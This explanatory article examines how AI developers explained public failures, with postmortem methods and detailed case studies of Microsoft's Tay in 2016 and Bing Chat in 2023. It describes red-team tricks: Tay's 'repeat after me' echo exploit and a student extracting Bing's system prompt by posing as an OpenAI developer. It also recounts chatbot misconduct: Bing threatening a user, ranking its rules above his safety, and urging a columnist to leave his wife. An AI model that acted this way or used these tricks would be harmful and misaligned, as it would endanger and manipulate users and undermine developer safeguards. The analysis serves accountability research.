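# How AI developers explained their systems' public failures, and what the explanations left out

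## What a developer postmortem is and how to test the cause it names

When an artificial intelligence system misbehaves in public, the company that built it usually publishes the first explanation, and often the only one. Engineers call this a postmortem if it describes what failed, why it failed and what will change. The named cause is the factor that the developer publicly blames. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack for its chatbot Tay's offensive tweets in 2016, and long conversations for Bing Chat's outbursts in 2023. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's flattery in 2025, and its odd tendency to mention goblins in 2026, to the scores used in training. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, attributed its chatbot Grok's failures in 2025 to unauthorized edits to the bot's instructions and to a code update. In 2026, several companies blamed misconfigured tests for misconduct by AI agents, which are programs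 that carry out tasks on their own.

A developer's postmortem can be true and still leave out most of what a reader needs to judge it. Outsiders mostly work from screenshots, without access to the developer's logs, training records and internal email.

### From server outages to chatbots

The practice comes from companies that run large online services. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of its book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping such services running), defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the steps staff took to resolve it, its root causes and the follow-up actions. Google's teams write one when users notice an outage, when any data is lost, or when an engineer has to roll back a release to an earlier version. Senior engineers then review the draft and ask, among other things, whether the root cause is "sufficiently deep".

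Google wants postmortems to be "blameless". The writer assumes that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, and looks for why that information was wrong or incomplete. The practice began in healthcare and aviation, where mistakes can kill and people who fear punishment don't report them.

This rule makes sense for colleagues who need each other to speak freely, and Google wrote it for documents that circulate mainly inside the company. When a company publishes a blameless account of its own conduct, the readers are customers, regulators and people the product harmed, who may well want to know who approved the release and what that person had heard beforehand. The blameless style offers a respectable reason to leave this out, but a writer can follow this style and still report that managers saw a warning and went ahead, without accusing any of them of bad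 faith.

A second difficulty is that the cause of a chatbot's fault is harder to prove than the cause of a server outage. When a server goes down, a monitoring system usually records the minute, and engineers can look through the list of recent changes, find the faulty one and often reproduce the failure on a test machine. A chatbot's underlying model, meaning the trained network as distinct from the prompts, filters and code around it, consists of billions of numbers, none of which can be read as an instruction to flatter the user. The same question can draw different replies on different runs, so a fault shows up as a rate, and people also disagree about whether a given reply is a fault at all. The cleanest experiment would be to retrain the model without the suspected cause, but that can take more time and money than a company will spend on an explanation. OpenAI's longer account of ChatGPT's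 flattery does follow the format of an outage postmortem, and the programmer Simon Willison wrote that it reminded him of a good one for a "personality bug" (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*).

### Where a chatbot can go wrong

A chatbot's reply depends on several layers, which the developer builds at different times and can change at very different speeds.

The training data is the lowest layer, and problems there are slow to fix. The developer trains the network on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and the model may later reproduce whatever that text contains, including abuse and conspiracy theories. According to the description of OpenAI's methods that Willison quotes, the company then trains the model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models.

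In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the developer scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score, called a reward signal, may come from a check that code runs or from users clicking a thumbs-up. Training favors whatever raises the score, which may differ from what the developer wanted.

The system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation to instruct the model, and users usually don't see it. An employee can rewrite it in minutes. Adding one sentence can change the tone of the whole product, and deleting that sentence can restore the original tone.

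Ordinary software around the model combines the system prompt, the conversation so far, any search results and any stored notes on the user, and passes the result to the model. It also runs the filters and, for an agent, controls which files and networks the agent can reach. A bug in this software can give the model the wrong text even though the model itself hasn't changed.

The next layer is what users enter, including questions, pasted documents, and attempts to provoke or trick the system. It is the only layer the developer doesn't write, but the developer chooses how long a conversation can run and whether the system learns from what people type.

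Finally, somebody decides to launch. That person judges whether the test results are good enough, how many people will get the product on the first day, and whether to act on warnings. Because this layer contains no software, a technical account can seem complete without it.

### Triggers, contributing causes and where to stop

Suppose a delivery van with bald tires skids into a parked car after the driver brakes for a dog that ran into the road. The dog is the trigger, the last event before the failure, without which the crash would not have happened when it did. The bald tires are a contributing cause, an existing condition without which the trigger would have done no harm. The owner's decision in the spring to put off replacing them is another contributing cause. If the owner announces that a dog caused the crash, he is telling the truth, but that explanation does nothing to keep his other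 vans from skidding the same way.

The facts of the crash don't determine how far back an inquiry should go. The condition of the tires depended on a budget, and the budget perhaps on a contract that left no money for maintenance. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight accident investigation manuals and found that each rested on assumptions about how accidents happen. All eight described an accident as the end of a chain of causes, though a complicated one. The causes that investigators found reflected those assumptions, and typically determined what was then fixed. By the same logic, a software team that looks for a bad change will probably find one.

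A 2010 study asked twenty-two investigators from rail, shipping, nuclear power, patient safety and other fields where they stop investigating. The most common answer was some version of "where a fix becomes available", according to *Stop Rules*, an article from the diving-safety company The Human Diver. The rule is sensible, since a finding helps nobody if nobody can act on it, but what counts as fixable depends on who is investigating. A chatbot's developer can revert a system prompt within an hour but can't retrain a model in a week, so developers' inquiries probably end at the prompt or the code more often than the facts warrant. This is an inference from other industries, and nobody seems to have measured it for AI companies.

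People also find it comforting to have an answer. *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*, a book chapter on accident investigation, borrows Nietzsche's idea that people settle for the first interpretation that puts the unknown in familiar terms. A summary of Lundberg and colleagues (2010), in *What you find is not always what you fix*, mentions both cognitive and political biases that steer investigators away from fixing what they have found.

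Hospitals have the longest record of trouble with this. Most of them investigate serious errors by root cause analysis, a procedure taken from other industries. In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) think the procedure has value but that hospitals adopted it without much attention to what had made it work elsewhere. They list eight challenges, including that many investigations are of doubtful quality, that political interests can easily capture them, and that the remedies that follow are weak. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations in adult community mental health services*, a review of research, criticizes the phrase "root cause" because it suggests that a single cause leads to the harm in a straight line.

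### How companies have responded when AI failed

After an air crash in the United States, specialist teams investigate and the National Transportation Safety Board publishes a detailed record. Most AI failures get no similar investigation or record, so researchers comparing companies' explanations have to work from databases of press reports.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analyzed 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database. In 2023, the database's editors had begun tagging official responses from the companies involved, and they had tagged 163 reports. Only five of these were official accounts that a developer or deployer had offered unprompted, and none contained enough technical detail for other engineers to learn from. Many of the rest recorded the reactions of victims or legislators, or quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist. These spokespeople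 often blamed somebody else. For example, when an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could tailor the algorithm to their own practice.

The count of five is startling, but it reflects what one group of editors tagged in a collection drawn heavily from English-language news. Richards and colleagues also downloaded the data in March 2025, weeks before OpenAI published its long account of ChatGPT's flattery.

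*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a larger set of 1,060 incidents from a different repository. AI companies made public statements in 489 cases, changed the design of a system in 109, and investigated themselves in 72. They often kept the results of those investigations internal. For example, the head of the design-software company Figma ordered a review of an AI feature that seemed to copy other people's work, but Figma never fully disclosed the findings. These figures may somewhat understate how often companies fix their systems, because companies also make changes that they never announce. A language model did most of the coding, and in a check against human coders it identified the type of action correctly 87 percent of the time.

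Prahl and Goh (2021), in *"Rogue machines" and crisis communication*, looked closely at what companies say, which neither of the other studies did. They reviewed 23 failures, along with each company's statements and the press coverage that followed. They found that several of the standard approaches in the crisis handbooks could work for AI failures, while others tended not to. They also saw a newer approach emerging, which they call mirroring because the company holds up a mirror to the public. The company takes advantage of the uncertainty about who is accountable for an AI system's actions and attributes the failure to people's misuse of the technology.

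Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025), in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, tested whether expressing sympathy helps a company that blames its customers for a chatbot's failure. They showed 586 Americans a news story about a fictitious airline whose chatbot had failed. Depending on the version, the story blamed the airline, the chatbot, its developer or the customers. Participants then read a reply in which the airline blamed the customers, with or without expressing sympathy for them. With sympathy, the airline's reputation scored about 4.3 on a seven-point scale, whomever the story had blamed. Without it, the score was 3.96 when the story had also blamed customers and 3.46 when it had blamed anyone else. Since the airline denied responsibility in every version, the experiment cannot show whether accepting it would have been better for the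 airline's reputation.

Other research suggests that it might not have mattered much, provided that the airline admitted something. PR Daily's *The best way to respond to an AI crisis* reports a study in which a researcher named Choi compared apologies, excuses and denials after AI failures. Denials did worst, and excuses did about as well as apologies. A company that reads this research has little reason to stay silent and some reason to acknowledge the problem quickly while naming a cause that reduces its share of the blame.

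### Why an account may be incomplete

Legal liability is the most obvious motive for saying little, since plaintiffs can quote a public admission in court. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a 2023 lawsuit in which families of deceased patients alleged that the American insurer UnitedHealth had let an algorithm with a 90 percent error rate deny necessary care. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says it never used the tool to make coverage decisions. The company may be right, but readers should treat a statement made during a lawsuit as one side's argument.

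Reputation influences a developer's explanation less directly. People who see one AI system fail lose trust in others, and they blame a company more if it has overstated what its AI can do, according to *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* (De Freitas, 2025). A developer that sells the same model in many products therefore benefits if the public blames a replaceable part, such as a prompt. Competition also discourages disclosure, because an exact description of the training data and reward signals would show rivals how the product works.

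A postmortem can also be incomplete for innocent reasons. Companies write under pressure in the first days, before they know much. Willison called OpenAI's first post on the flattery episode "relatively thin" and welcomed the fuller one that followed, though even there OpenAI spoke of an "early assessment". When a developer changes several things in one release, its engineers may not know which of them mattered. Privacy also limits what developers can publish. Google keeps all information that might identify a user out of even its internal postmortems. Security is another limit, since publishing the exact wording that got past a filter would help others do the same.

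An outsider can't easily tell whether a developer left out a fact innocently or out of self-interest. It is fair to call an omission convenient only where the evidence shows that the developer knew the fact and gained by leaving it out.

### Five questions for any named cause

1. Does the behavior start, stop and stay where it should if the named cause is the right one? If an edit to the system prompt made a chatbot rant, nobody should have a rant on record from before the edit, the rants should end when the developer removes it, and other products that run the same model without that prompt should behave normally. Timing can mislead. Developers bundle changes together, and users report far more examples once the newspapers have taken up a story, so the apparent start of a fault may only be the start of the attention.

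2. Could that cause produce the behavior alone? A dog does not make a van with good tires skid. If someone gives the same instruction to a different model and nothing untoward happens, then something in the original model was contributing. Outsiders can sometimes run this test themselves, provided that the developer has published the prompt.

3. Who had been warned, and who decided to launch? The useful evidence consists of testers' notes, outside researchers' reports and earlier incidents of the same type. Hindsight is a real hazard here, because somebody has doubts about almost every release. A warning should count for more if it described the failure that actually came, and if it reached the person who made the decision.

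4. Did the fix match the cause, and did the problem return? A developer that blames its users and then retrains its model has acted on a contributing cause, whatever it said in public, although it may only have been careful. The opposite mismatch is common in hospitals. *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, an article on patient safety, cites a study by Kellogg and colleagues in which the usual remedy after a root cause analysis was more training or a reminder of the rules, and seldom a redesign. Recurrence is the strongest sign that a remedy missed. Boeing dismissed its chief executive after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, and in 2024 a door plug blew off another 737 MAX in flight; the mechanical fault was a new one, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* puts it down to the same lapses in quality and safety. The absence of a recurrence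 proves less, particularly if the company has withdrawn the product.

5. What evidence can an outsider check? A bare statement by the developer sits at one end. Documents that the developer chose to release are worth more, though the choice was the developer's: Tesla, facing a lawsuit over a crash, published vehicle logs that suggested driver error, as Xiao and colleagues note. Archived conversations, dated release notes, court filings and tests that outsiders have repeated on the same version of the model are better still, because they can prove the developer wrong.

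## Tay in 2016 and the coordinated attack

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe on 23 March 2016. The company's research and Bing search divisions gave it the manner of a flippant young American woman and aimed it at 18- to 24-year-olds. Before the release, Microsoft researcher Kati London said that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, according to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*.

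Within hours Tay was praising Hitler, denying the Holocaust and insulting Zoe Quinn, a game designer whom online mobs had already harassed. Microsoft deleted some of the tweets and took the bot offline about sixteen hours after launch. By then Tay had sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). In *Talking to Bots* (2016), the communication scholars Neff and Nagy report about 93,000 tweets on the account at the end of April, and the deletions may explain the difference. Neither source gives the number of offensive tweets.

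Tay came back online on 30 March. It tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop, sending "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it down again and made the account private. Microsoft said it had put Tay online inadvertently during testing, and the bot's half-finished state fits that explanation. This second failure did not require an attack.

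### Lee's post, claim by claim

Microsoft's explanation changed over two days. An early statement, which The Washington Times (2016) reprinted, described Tay as a machine learning project and said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". On Thursday a spokesperson instead blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", as eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports. On Friday, 25 March, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, published the full account, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), which called the effort an attack.

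Lee's central claim was that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He offered no evidence of the coordination. He didn't identify the vulnerability either, but he wrote that his staff were hard at work on "the specific vulnerability", so they evidently thought they knew what it was.

He also wrote that Microsoft had built in extensive filtering, studied how different groups of users interacted with Tay, and stress-tested it. Some outside evidence supports the claim about filtering. Tay gave stock answers about Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014, and about Gamergate, the harassment campaign that had targeted Quinn, though some observers suspected that staff added the Gamergate reply during the day. The claim about stress tests is harder to assess. Lee said they were meant to make talking to Tay "a positive experience", and a bot could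 pass such a test even if nobody had tried to make it say something vile. He also said that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but he didn't list them or publish any results.

Lee also cited XiaoIce to reassure readers. XiaoIce was a Microsoft chatbot that had run in China since 2014 and that, he said, about 40 million people used. Microsoft built Tay to find out whether such a bot would captivate people in "a radically different cultural environment".

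Finally, Lee took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". This was a real admission, and some critics gave him credit for it. The AI researcher Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, thought that Microsoft should have known better but had owned its mistake, unlike a fellow bot-maker who denied responsibility for what his Twitter bots did. But Lee accepted responsibility only for a failure of foresight. He did not say who had decided that Tay should have the vulnerable function or who had approved the release.

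### Three ways to get an offensive tweet

The simplest way to make Tay tweet something offensive was to write "repeat after me". Tay would agree to do its best, then tweet whatever the user typed next. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who spotted this early, wrote in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) that he had analyzed tens of thousands of tweets and that users had almost always dictated the offensive ones. Trolls would take a screenshot of only the last line, so that the words seemed to be Tay's own. Ottenheimer gave no counts and described the exchanges he published as a small, non-random sample, so readers have only his word for "almost always". Reporters at The Verge, in an article preserved by the AI Incident Database, also concluded that many of the nastiest tweets were copies, but that some of the strange ones were unprompted. Users also sent Tay pictures of Hitler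 to exploit a game in which it circled a face in a photograph and wrote a message over it.

A second possibility is that Tay learned abuse from some users and repeated it to others. Many newspapers preferred this explanation, and Microsoft's own publicity encouraged it. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, described a system that recorded, sliced and reassembled users' text for later replies and tweets. He thought "learning" was too grand a word for this. According to Neff and Nagy, Tay and XiaoIce both searched a store of past conversations and ranked the possible answers. If users' messages went into that store, Tay could repeat one person's insult in a reply to another.

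But evidence that this happened is thin. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, examined the episode on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). He first wrote that trolls had planted phrases which Tay then reused. He withdrew the claim later that day because he had searched for planted text that Tay had reused and found none. He had no access to Microsoft's logs, and a short search of a partly deleted account can't rule the mechanism out. It certainly can occur. Thomas quotes another developer whose chatbot became "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on, and who used his logs to trace the fault to a single vitriolic user, with no coordination needed.

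In the third mechanism, Tay composed offensive sentences itself from material it already had. During a banal conversation, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". A reporter for MIT Technology Review tweeted that she doubted Tay could summarize an encyclopedia entry, and Tay replied with a remark about Taylor Swift and rape. When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* interprets this last reply as word association, in which Tay identified "Holocaust" as a noun and drew on whatever its training and later conversations had connected with it.

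The machine-learning blogger Smerity argued in *TayAndYou* that Tay was toxic before its public release. According to Neville Hobson, another blogger, Microsoft had said that it built Tay from public data which the team had "cleaned and filtered". Both claims could be true if the cleaning was poor. Without the logs, outsiders can't tell which of Tay's lines came from its original data and which it picked up from users after its release.

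A coordinated attack explains the dictated tweets well, since somebody had to type each of them, and it would explain the learned ones if there were any. It does little to explain the composed ones. The question about the Holocaust may have been bait, but a curious schoolchild could have asked it in the same words, and the person who asked about Ricky Gervais seems to have wanted an answer. The command probably produced most of the worst tweets, so the cause Lee named explains a large part of the failure, but he did not indicate in his post that it left anything unexplained.

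### The evidence of organized abuse

People did gather to abuse Tay, on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose users enjoy provoking outsiders. Know Your Meme's *Tay AI* dates the first post there to about 2 pm Eastern time on launch day, and the thread drew 315 replies and more than fifteen screenshots. Thomas gives the time as 11 am, which matches if he was using Pacific time. By his account, the board's users goaded Tay more or less at random for almost six hours, which amused them but did not corrupt it. At about 4:50 pm a Twitter user stumbled on "repeat after me". Five minutes later somebody posted instructions on /pol/, with an example showing that they worked.

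Word also spread on 8chan, a similar forum, and BuzzFeed News describes onlookers joining in once they saw that Tay would say almost anything. This was loose coordination, in which people shared a trick in a known place and egged each other on. Nothing in the threads that Thomas describes suggests a plan or a division of labor, and the trick required neither. In the magazine Reason, Walker (2016) attributed part of the trouble to "a poorly conceived piece of programming" that internet users had figured out, after which the forum users began feeding Tay the most offensive things they could think of. The forums can explain why there were so many dictated tweets in one evening, though a single user who knew the three words could produce any one of them.

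### What Lee left out

The largest omission from Microsoft's explanation is what the vulnerability was. The usual security reason for withholding such details was weak, because Tay was offline and journalists had already printed the command that exploited it. Microsoft almost certainly knew the missing fact, but it is less clear whether the company gained by leaving it out. "Vulnerability" suggests a hidden flaw that takes some skill to find, while a plain statement that Tay would publish anything a stranger dictated would have led readers to ask who had thought that was a good idea. But anyone who followed the press coverage could learn about the command, so the vagueness can't have protected the company much.

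Nobody outside Microsoft has established why Tay had the function. Exploring Possibility Space guesses that engineers wrote it early on for their own convenience and that poor quality control let it through to the public. In a follow-up, *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas traced it to ALICE, an old open-source chatbot whose rule files contain entries for "repeat after me" and "repeat this". The evidence is weaker than the title suggests, because when he tried the public version of ALICE, "repeat this" produced an echo but "repeat after me" produced only three dots. BuzzFeed News classed the command among Tay's playful functions, and Microsoft did advertise games to play with the bot, so somebody may have included it on purpose. A forgotten tool would point to careless testing, while a deliberate game would mean that Microsoft had considered the function but failed to imagine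 how people would use it on Twitter.

The decision to let Tay learn from strangers is easier to understand, because such learning was the purpose of the project. Lee wrote that Microsoft expected the AI to get "better and better" through more interaction. In a report preserved by the AI Incident Database, a technologist pointed out that a bot with fixed data couldn't have talked about the day's news or weather, though he also called these Microsoft's choices. Unlike Facebook's assistant M, which had appeared the previous August, Tay had no people making the final decision on what it said. Hammond listed other precautions that critics had already suggested: a list of forbidden terms, a bar on learning from any single user, and a rule against using newly learned material in public. He called them obvious but thought none would cure the underlying problem, that Tay didn't understand what it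 was saying.

XiaoIce's record in China gave Microsoft little evidence of how Tay would fare. Users mostly had playful or consoling chats with XiaoIce, often when they were lonely or had lost a job, and Neff and Nagy note that the Chinese networks were less public than Twitter. People have more reason to make a bot repeat their words on Twitter than in a private chat, because anyone can see the result under the bot's name and share a screenshot. Twitter was also already notorious for harassment, and Motherboard criticized Lee for citing XiaoIce as though its lack of trouble in China explained how Microsoft had missed this. Lee had been cautious about the technology that month. On the day Tay launched, Fortune (2016) reported that he had told a conference Microsoft was not ready to build XiaoIce's techniques into Cortana, its digital assistant. His reasons may have been unrelated to abuse,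 but Microsoft was keeping the techniques out of Cortana while releasing a relative of XiaoIce to all of Twitter.

### Whether Microsoft should have seen it coming

*Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, a 2017 paper by the computer ethicists Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, argues that Microsoft should have foreseen Tay's failure. The paper calls Tay learning software, meaning a program that changes itself in response to its interactions. Ordinary software stops changing when the developer releases it, so someone can usually trace a failure to a line of code. Learning software keeps changing as the public uses it, and its developers can't know how it will end up. They should therefore expect to be surprised and take precautions before release. The three ethicists had published versions of this warning in 2008 and 2011, writing in the second that they would prefer artificial agents to be "boringly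 predictable".

They also fault how Microsoft ran the experiment. They argue that if people had checked Tay's output for at least the first 24 hours, as they should have, the public would have seen none of the abuse and the trolls would have concluded that their tricks had failed. They could not tell from Lee's post how closely anyone was watching, or whether Microsoft pulled Tay because of the tweets or the outcry. They add that a university ethics board would probably have rejected the experiment.

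The advice about monitoring holds however the tweets came about. The larger argument depends on Tay's learning having caused the failure. If users dictated most of the tweets through the echo command, that argument addresses a danger that Tay posed but that may hardly have materialized. An echo command is very predictable, and a tester could have found this one in a minute. The case against Microsoft is therefore stronger than the three ethicists make it, although on different grounds.

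Their general warnings are also weak evidence of what Microsoft knew, since nobody has shown that anyone on the Tay team read them. The same is true of the research Neff and Nagy cite, which had found as early as 2001 that people tend to bully and insult chatbots. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog claimed to have worked on Tay at Microsoft Research and to have left over the project's direction. The claim can't be checked, and the commenter didn't say that the disagreement was about abuse.

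Neff and Nagy studied how people assigned blame for Tay. They collected 1,000 tweets about it, each from a different user, and found two main attitudes. Some people saw Tay as a victim, an innocent that humanity had corrupted, while others saw it as a threat and a sign of machines slipping out of control. Neff and Nagy think both attitudes miss that Tay's behavior arose from its design and its users together. They call this "symbiotic agency," meaning that people act through a tool, which in turn shapes what they do. They read Lee's post as an example of the common belief that a technology is sound so long as people use it as its designers intended. They don't try to explain how Tay worked internally, so their article can't show how much of the damage came from its design and how much from its users. It is more useful as a warning against asking whether Microsoft or the trolls caused Tay's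 tweets, since that question assumes that only one of them did.

*Tay is you*, a later study of how the media assigned responsibility, concludes that everyone who interacted with Tay shared responsibility for what it did, but only Microsoft had to account for it. The argument about Tay tends to confuse responsibility with accountability.

### Attack, poisoning or ordinary use

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later said that Tay had greatly influenced the company's approach to AI and taught it the importance of accountability. Security specialists adopted Tay as a standard example of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data that a system learns from. The label fits only if Tay stored the abuse and reused it, a claim that Thomas made and then retracted. Ottenheimer preferred to call the repeat command a backdoor, though he admitted that he was using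 the word liberally. The choice of term affects the repair. A company that blames poisoned data will screen what its system learns but may leave its next bot able to repeat anything on request, while one that blames the command will delete it but may leave bad training data alone. Microsoft replaced Tay with another chatbot, Zo, in December 2016, and Zo told a journalist who was discussing healthcare with it that the Quran was violent. That remark resembles the tweets that Tay composed itself, which an attack explains least.

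"Attack" is defensible as a technical term. Security engineers use it for any deliberate misuse of a system, including misuse of a function that works as intended, and the people on /pol/ certainly meant harm. But most readers of a corporate apology will picture a break-in, and the users did not use a stolen password or alter any code. They typed a command that was available to the public, and the bot followed it.

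Suppose a railway company leaves a microphone on in a station concourse, connected to the loudspeakers, and passers-by shout obscenities into it. The passers-by are to blame for the obscenities, but it would still be odd for the company to say that its public-address system had been attacked, especially if it had put up a sign inviting people to speak.

User provocation plainly triggered Tay's dictated tweets, but how much it explains depends on how unusual the provocation was. If a system fails only after an expert has spent weeks looking for a weakness, the expert's effort explains most of the failure, and the developer may have done everything anyone could reasonably ask. But when typing three words is enough, some user will eventually type them, and the weakness in the system explains more than the user who found it first. It also matters whether the developer invited the behavior. Microsoft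 had asked the public to talk to Tay and shape it, on a network where it could expect some users to be malicious.

The same test applies whenever a developer attributes a failure to what users did, as Microsoft did in 2023 when it linked Bing Chat's outbursts to long sessions, and as Musk did in 2025 when he claimed that people had manipulated Grok. The test requires knowing what the users typed. For Tay, that evidence consists mostly of screenshots, many of which the trolls cropped. Lee's post did not explain where any of Tay's tweets had come from, and Hammond hoped that Tay itself would return and answer the public's questions about the source of each one.

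## Bing Chat in 2023 and the long sessions

Seven years after Tay, another Microsoft chatbot misbehaved in public, and this time the company mainly blamed the length of the conversations. On 7 February 2023 it had released a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model and could search the web before answering. Microsoft gradually gave access to people on a waiting list. It had instructed the chatbot to keep its internal codename, Sydney, secret, but the chatbot soon revealed it to several users. By the middle of the month, people were posting conversations in which the chatbot had insulted, threatened or courted them.

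### Three conversations that went wrong

On 12 February 2023 a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked where *Avatar* was showing. The bot replied that the sequel, released the previous December, was not out yet. It gave the day's date correctly, but when the user pointed out the contradiction, it changed the year to 2022 and kept to it. When the user said their phone showed 2023, the bot suggested that the phone might have a virus. As the user kept trying, the bot became hostile, writing "You are wasting my time and yours" and later "You have not been a good user". In its last reply it told the user to apologize, drop the subject or start again "with a better attitude", and a button appeared with a ready-made apology. Willison (2023) collected this exchange and several others in *Bing: "I will not harm you unless you harm me first"*. He was fairly sure that the screenshots were genuine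 because they were so consistent with the other examples.

Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, got Bing Chat to print what appeared to be its system prompt by claiming to be an OpenAI developer, and tweeted about it. He then asked the bot what it knew about him, what its honest opinion of him was, and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. The bot searched the web, found the tweets, and replied that he was "a potential threat to my integrity and safety". It said its rules mattered more, promised not to harm him "unless you harm me first", and warned that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #1* that this exchange could be said to have started it all.

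The most famous conversation was on the evening of Valentine's Day, when Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times who had seen the screenshots, tried the bot himself. He talked to it for about two hours, producing a 10,000-word transcript, as he explained in The Ringer's *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild and Why AI Could Be the Story of the Decade* (2023). He asked about its "shadow self", the part of the psyche that a person represses. According to Fortune (2023), the bot's replies went from cordial to mistrustful to lovestruck. Roose wrote in his column, which also ran as The Irish Times' *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it. Here's why* (2023), that the bot described fantasies of hacking computers and spreading misinformation. It then declared "out of nowhere" that it loved him, and tried to persuade him to leave his wife.

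### Microsoft's explanation and the turn limit

Microsoft published its explanation, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, a little over a week after the launch. Most of the post concerned search results, bugs and feature requests. One passage dealt with the outbursts. Microsoft wrote that in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions", Bing could become repetitive, or users could prompt or provoke it into answers that were "not necessarily helpful or in line with our designed tone".

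Microsoft named two causes. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which questions it was answering. The model also sometimes mirrored the tone of the questions, which could lead to "a style we didn't intend". The company added that this took a lot of prompting and that most users would never see it.

The post also reported that 71 percent of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up. That figure covered answers in general, so readers can learn little from it about the conversations that went wrong. Approval is also a poor guide to whether an answer is good, as OpenAI found out in 2025.

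On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, with a turn being one question and Bing's reply. After the fifth turn the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the text of the old conversation so that the model would not "get confused". Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

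Users complained, and within days Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, with 100 per day to follow. In *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, it described the original problem as "a handful of cases" and announced a setting that would let users choose a more precise or more creative tone.

The 1 percent figure seems to show that long sessions were rare, but it doesn't show how many conversations reached fifteen questions, the point at which the trouble supposedly began. If "messages" counts both sides, 50 messages make 25 turns, well past that point. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, said in The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* that 90 percent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. Together, the two figures put the share with fifteen or more questions between 1 and 10 percent, which is small but still more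 than a handful of conversations.

### Counting the turns

If long sessions caused the outbursts, the bot should have behaved well early in each conversation. Willison also reproduced a shorter conversation where a Reddit user asked whether the bot could remember their previous session. The bot said it could, displayed an empty box, and then wrote paragraphs about its lost memories, including the question "Why do I have to be Bing Search?" The table gives the turn at which each of the four conversations first clearly went wrong.

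| Conversation | First clear misbehavior | Turn | Would a five-turn limit have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What year it was | Accuses the user of wasting its time | 8th or later | Yes |
| Von Hagen | Calls him a threat and ranks its rules above his safety | Apparently the 1st | No |
| Roose | Declares its love | Probably well past the 15th | Yes |
| Lost memories | Repeats that it doesn't know what happened or what to do | Apparently the 3rd | No |

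These counts are approximate. Willison printed only highlights of the argument about the year, so the hostile reply came at the eighth turn or later. It would have reached Microsoft's threshold only if he had cut at least seven turns. The factual mistake that started the argument came at the second turn.

Von Hagen's exchange fits Microsoft's explanation worst, because nothing in the bot's reply required a long session. The reply begins "Hello, this is Bing", and under the rules that von Hagen had extracted, the bot was to introduce itself that way only at the start of a conversation. The reply seems to draw on three texts in the model's input. The phrase "confidential and permanent" and the offer to perform a harmful task "with a disclaimer" come from the rules. The accusation of hacking drew on his tweets, which the search had just retrieved, and the choice between rules and harm came from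 his question.

Roose's session fits Microsoft's explanation much better. If a question and its reply took 150 words together, the 10,000-word session had more than sixty turns. Roose also invited the bot to describe its darkest wishes, and a bot asked to do that will probably describe some. That matches what Microsoft wrote about provocation, but it doesn't account for the bot's declaration of love, which Roose had not asked for.

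Mirroring of the user's tone explains little of Bing's argument with a user about the year. The user was sometimes blunt ("you are wrong trust me on this one") but later offered to help and professed good intentions, and Bing's replies still became harsher. Von Hagen's question was also polite, though pointed.

Four conversations that spread because they were strange can't show what usually happened. Microsoft had the logs of every session, and it may have been right that most outbursts came late. But they could also come early, and Microsoft's limit of five questions per session suggests it knew this. If the trouble had started only at the fifteenth question, a limit of fourteen would have been enough, though Microsoft may have chosen five just to be safe.

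### Why a limit can work without showing the cause

If a car overheats after an hour on the motorway and the manufacturer tells owners to drive for no more than ten minutes at a time, the overheating will stop whether the fault is a leaking radiator, a weak pump or the wrong oil. The rule's success therefore doesn't show which part to replace.

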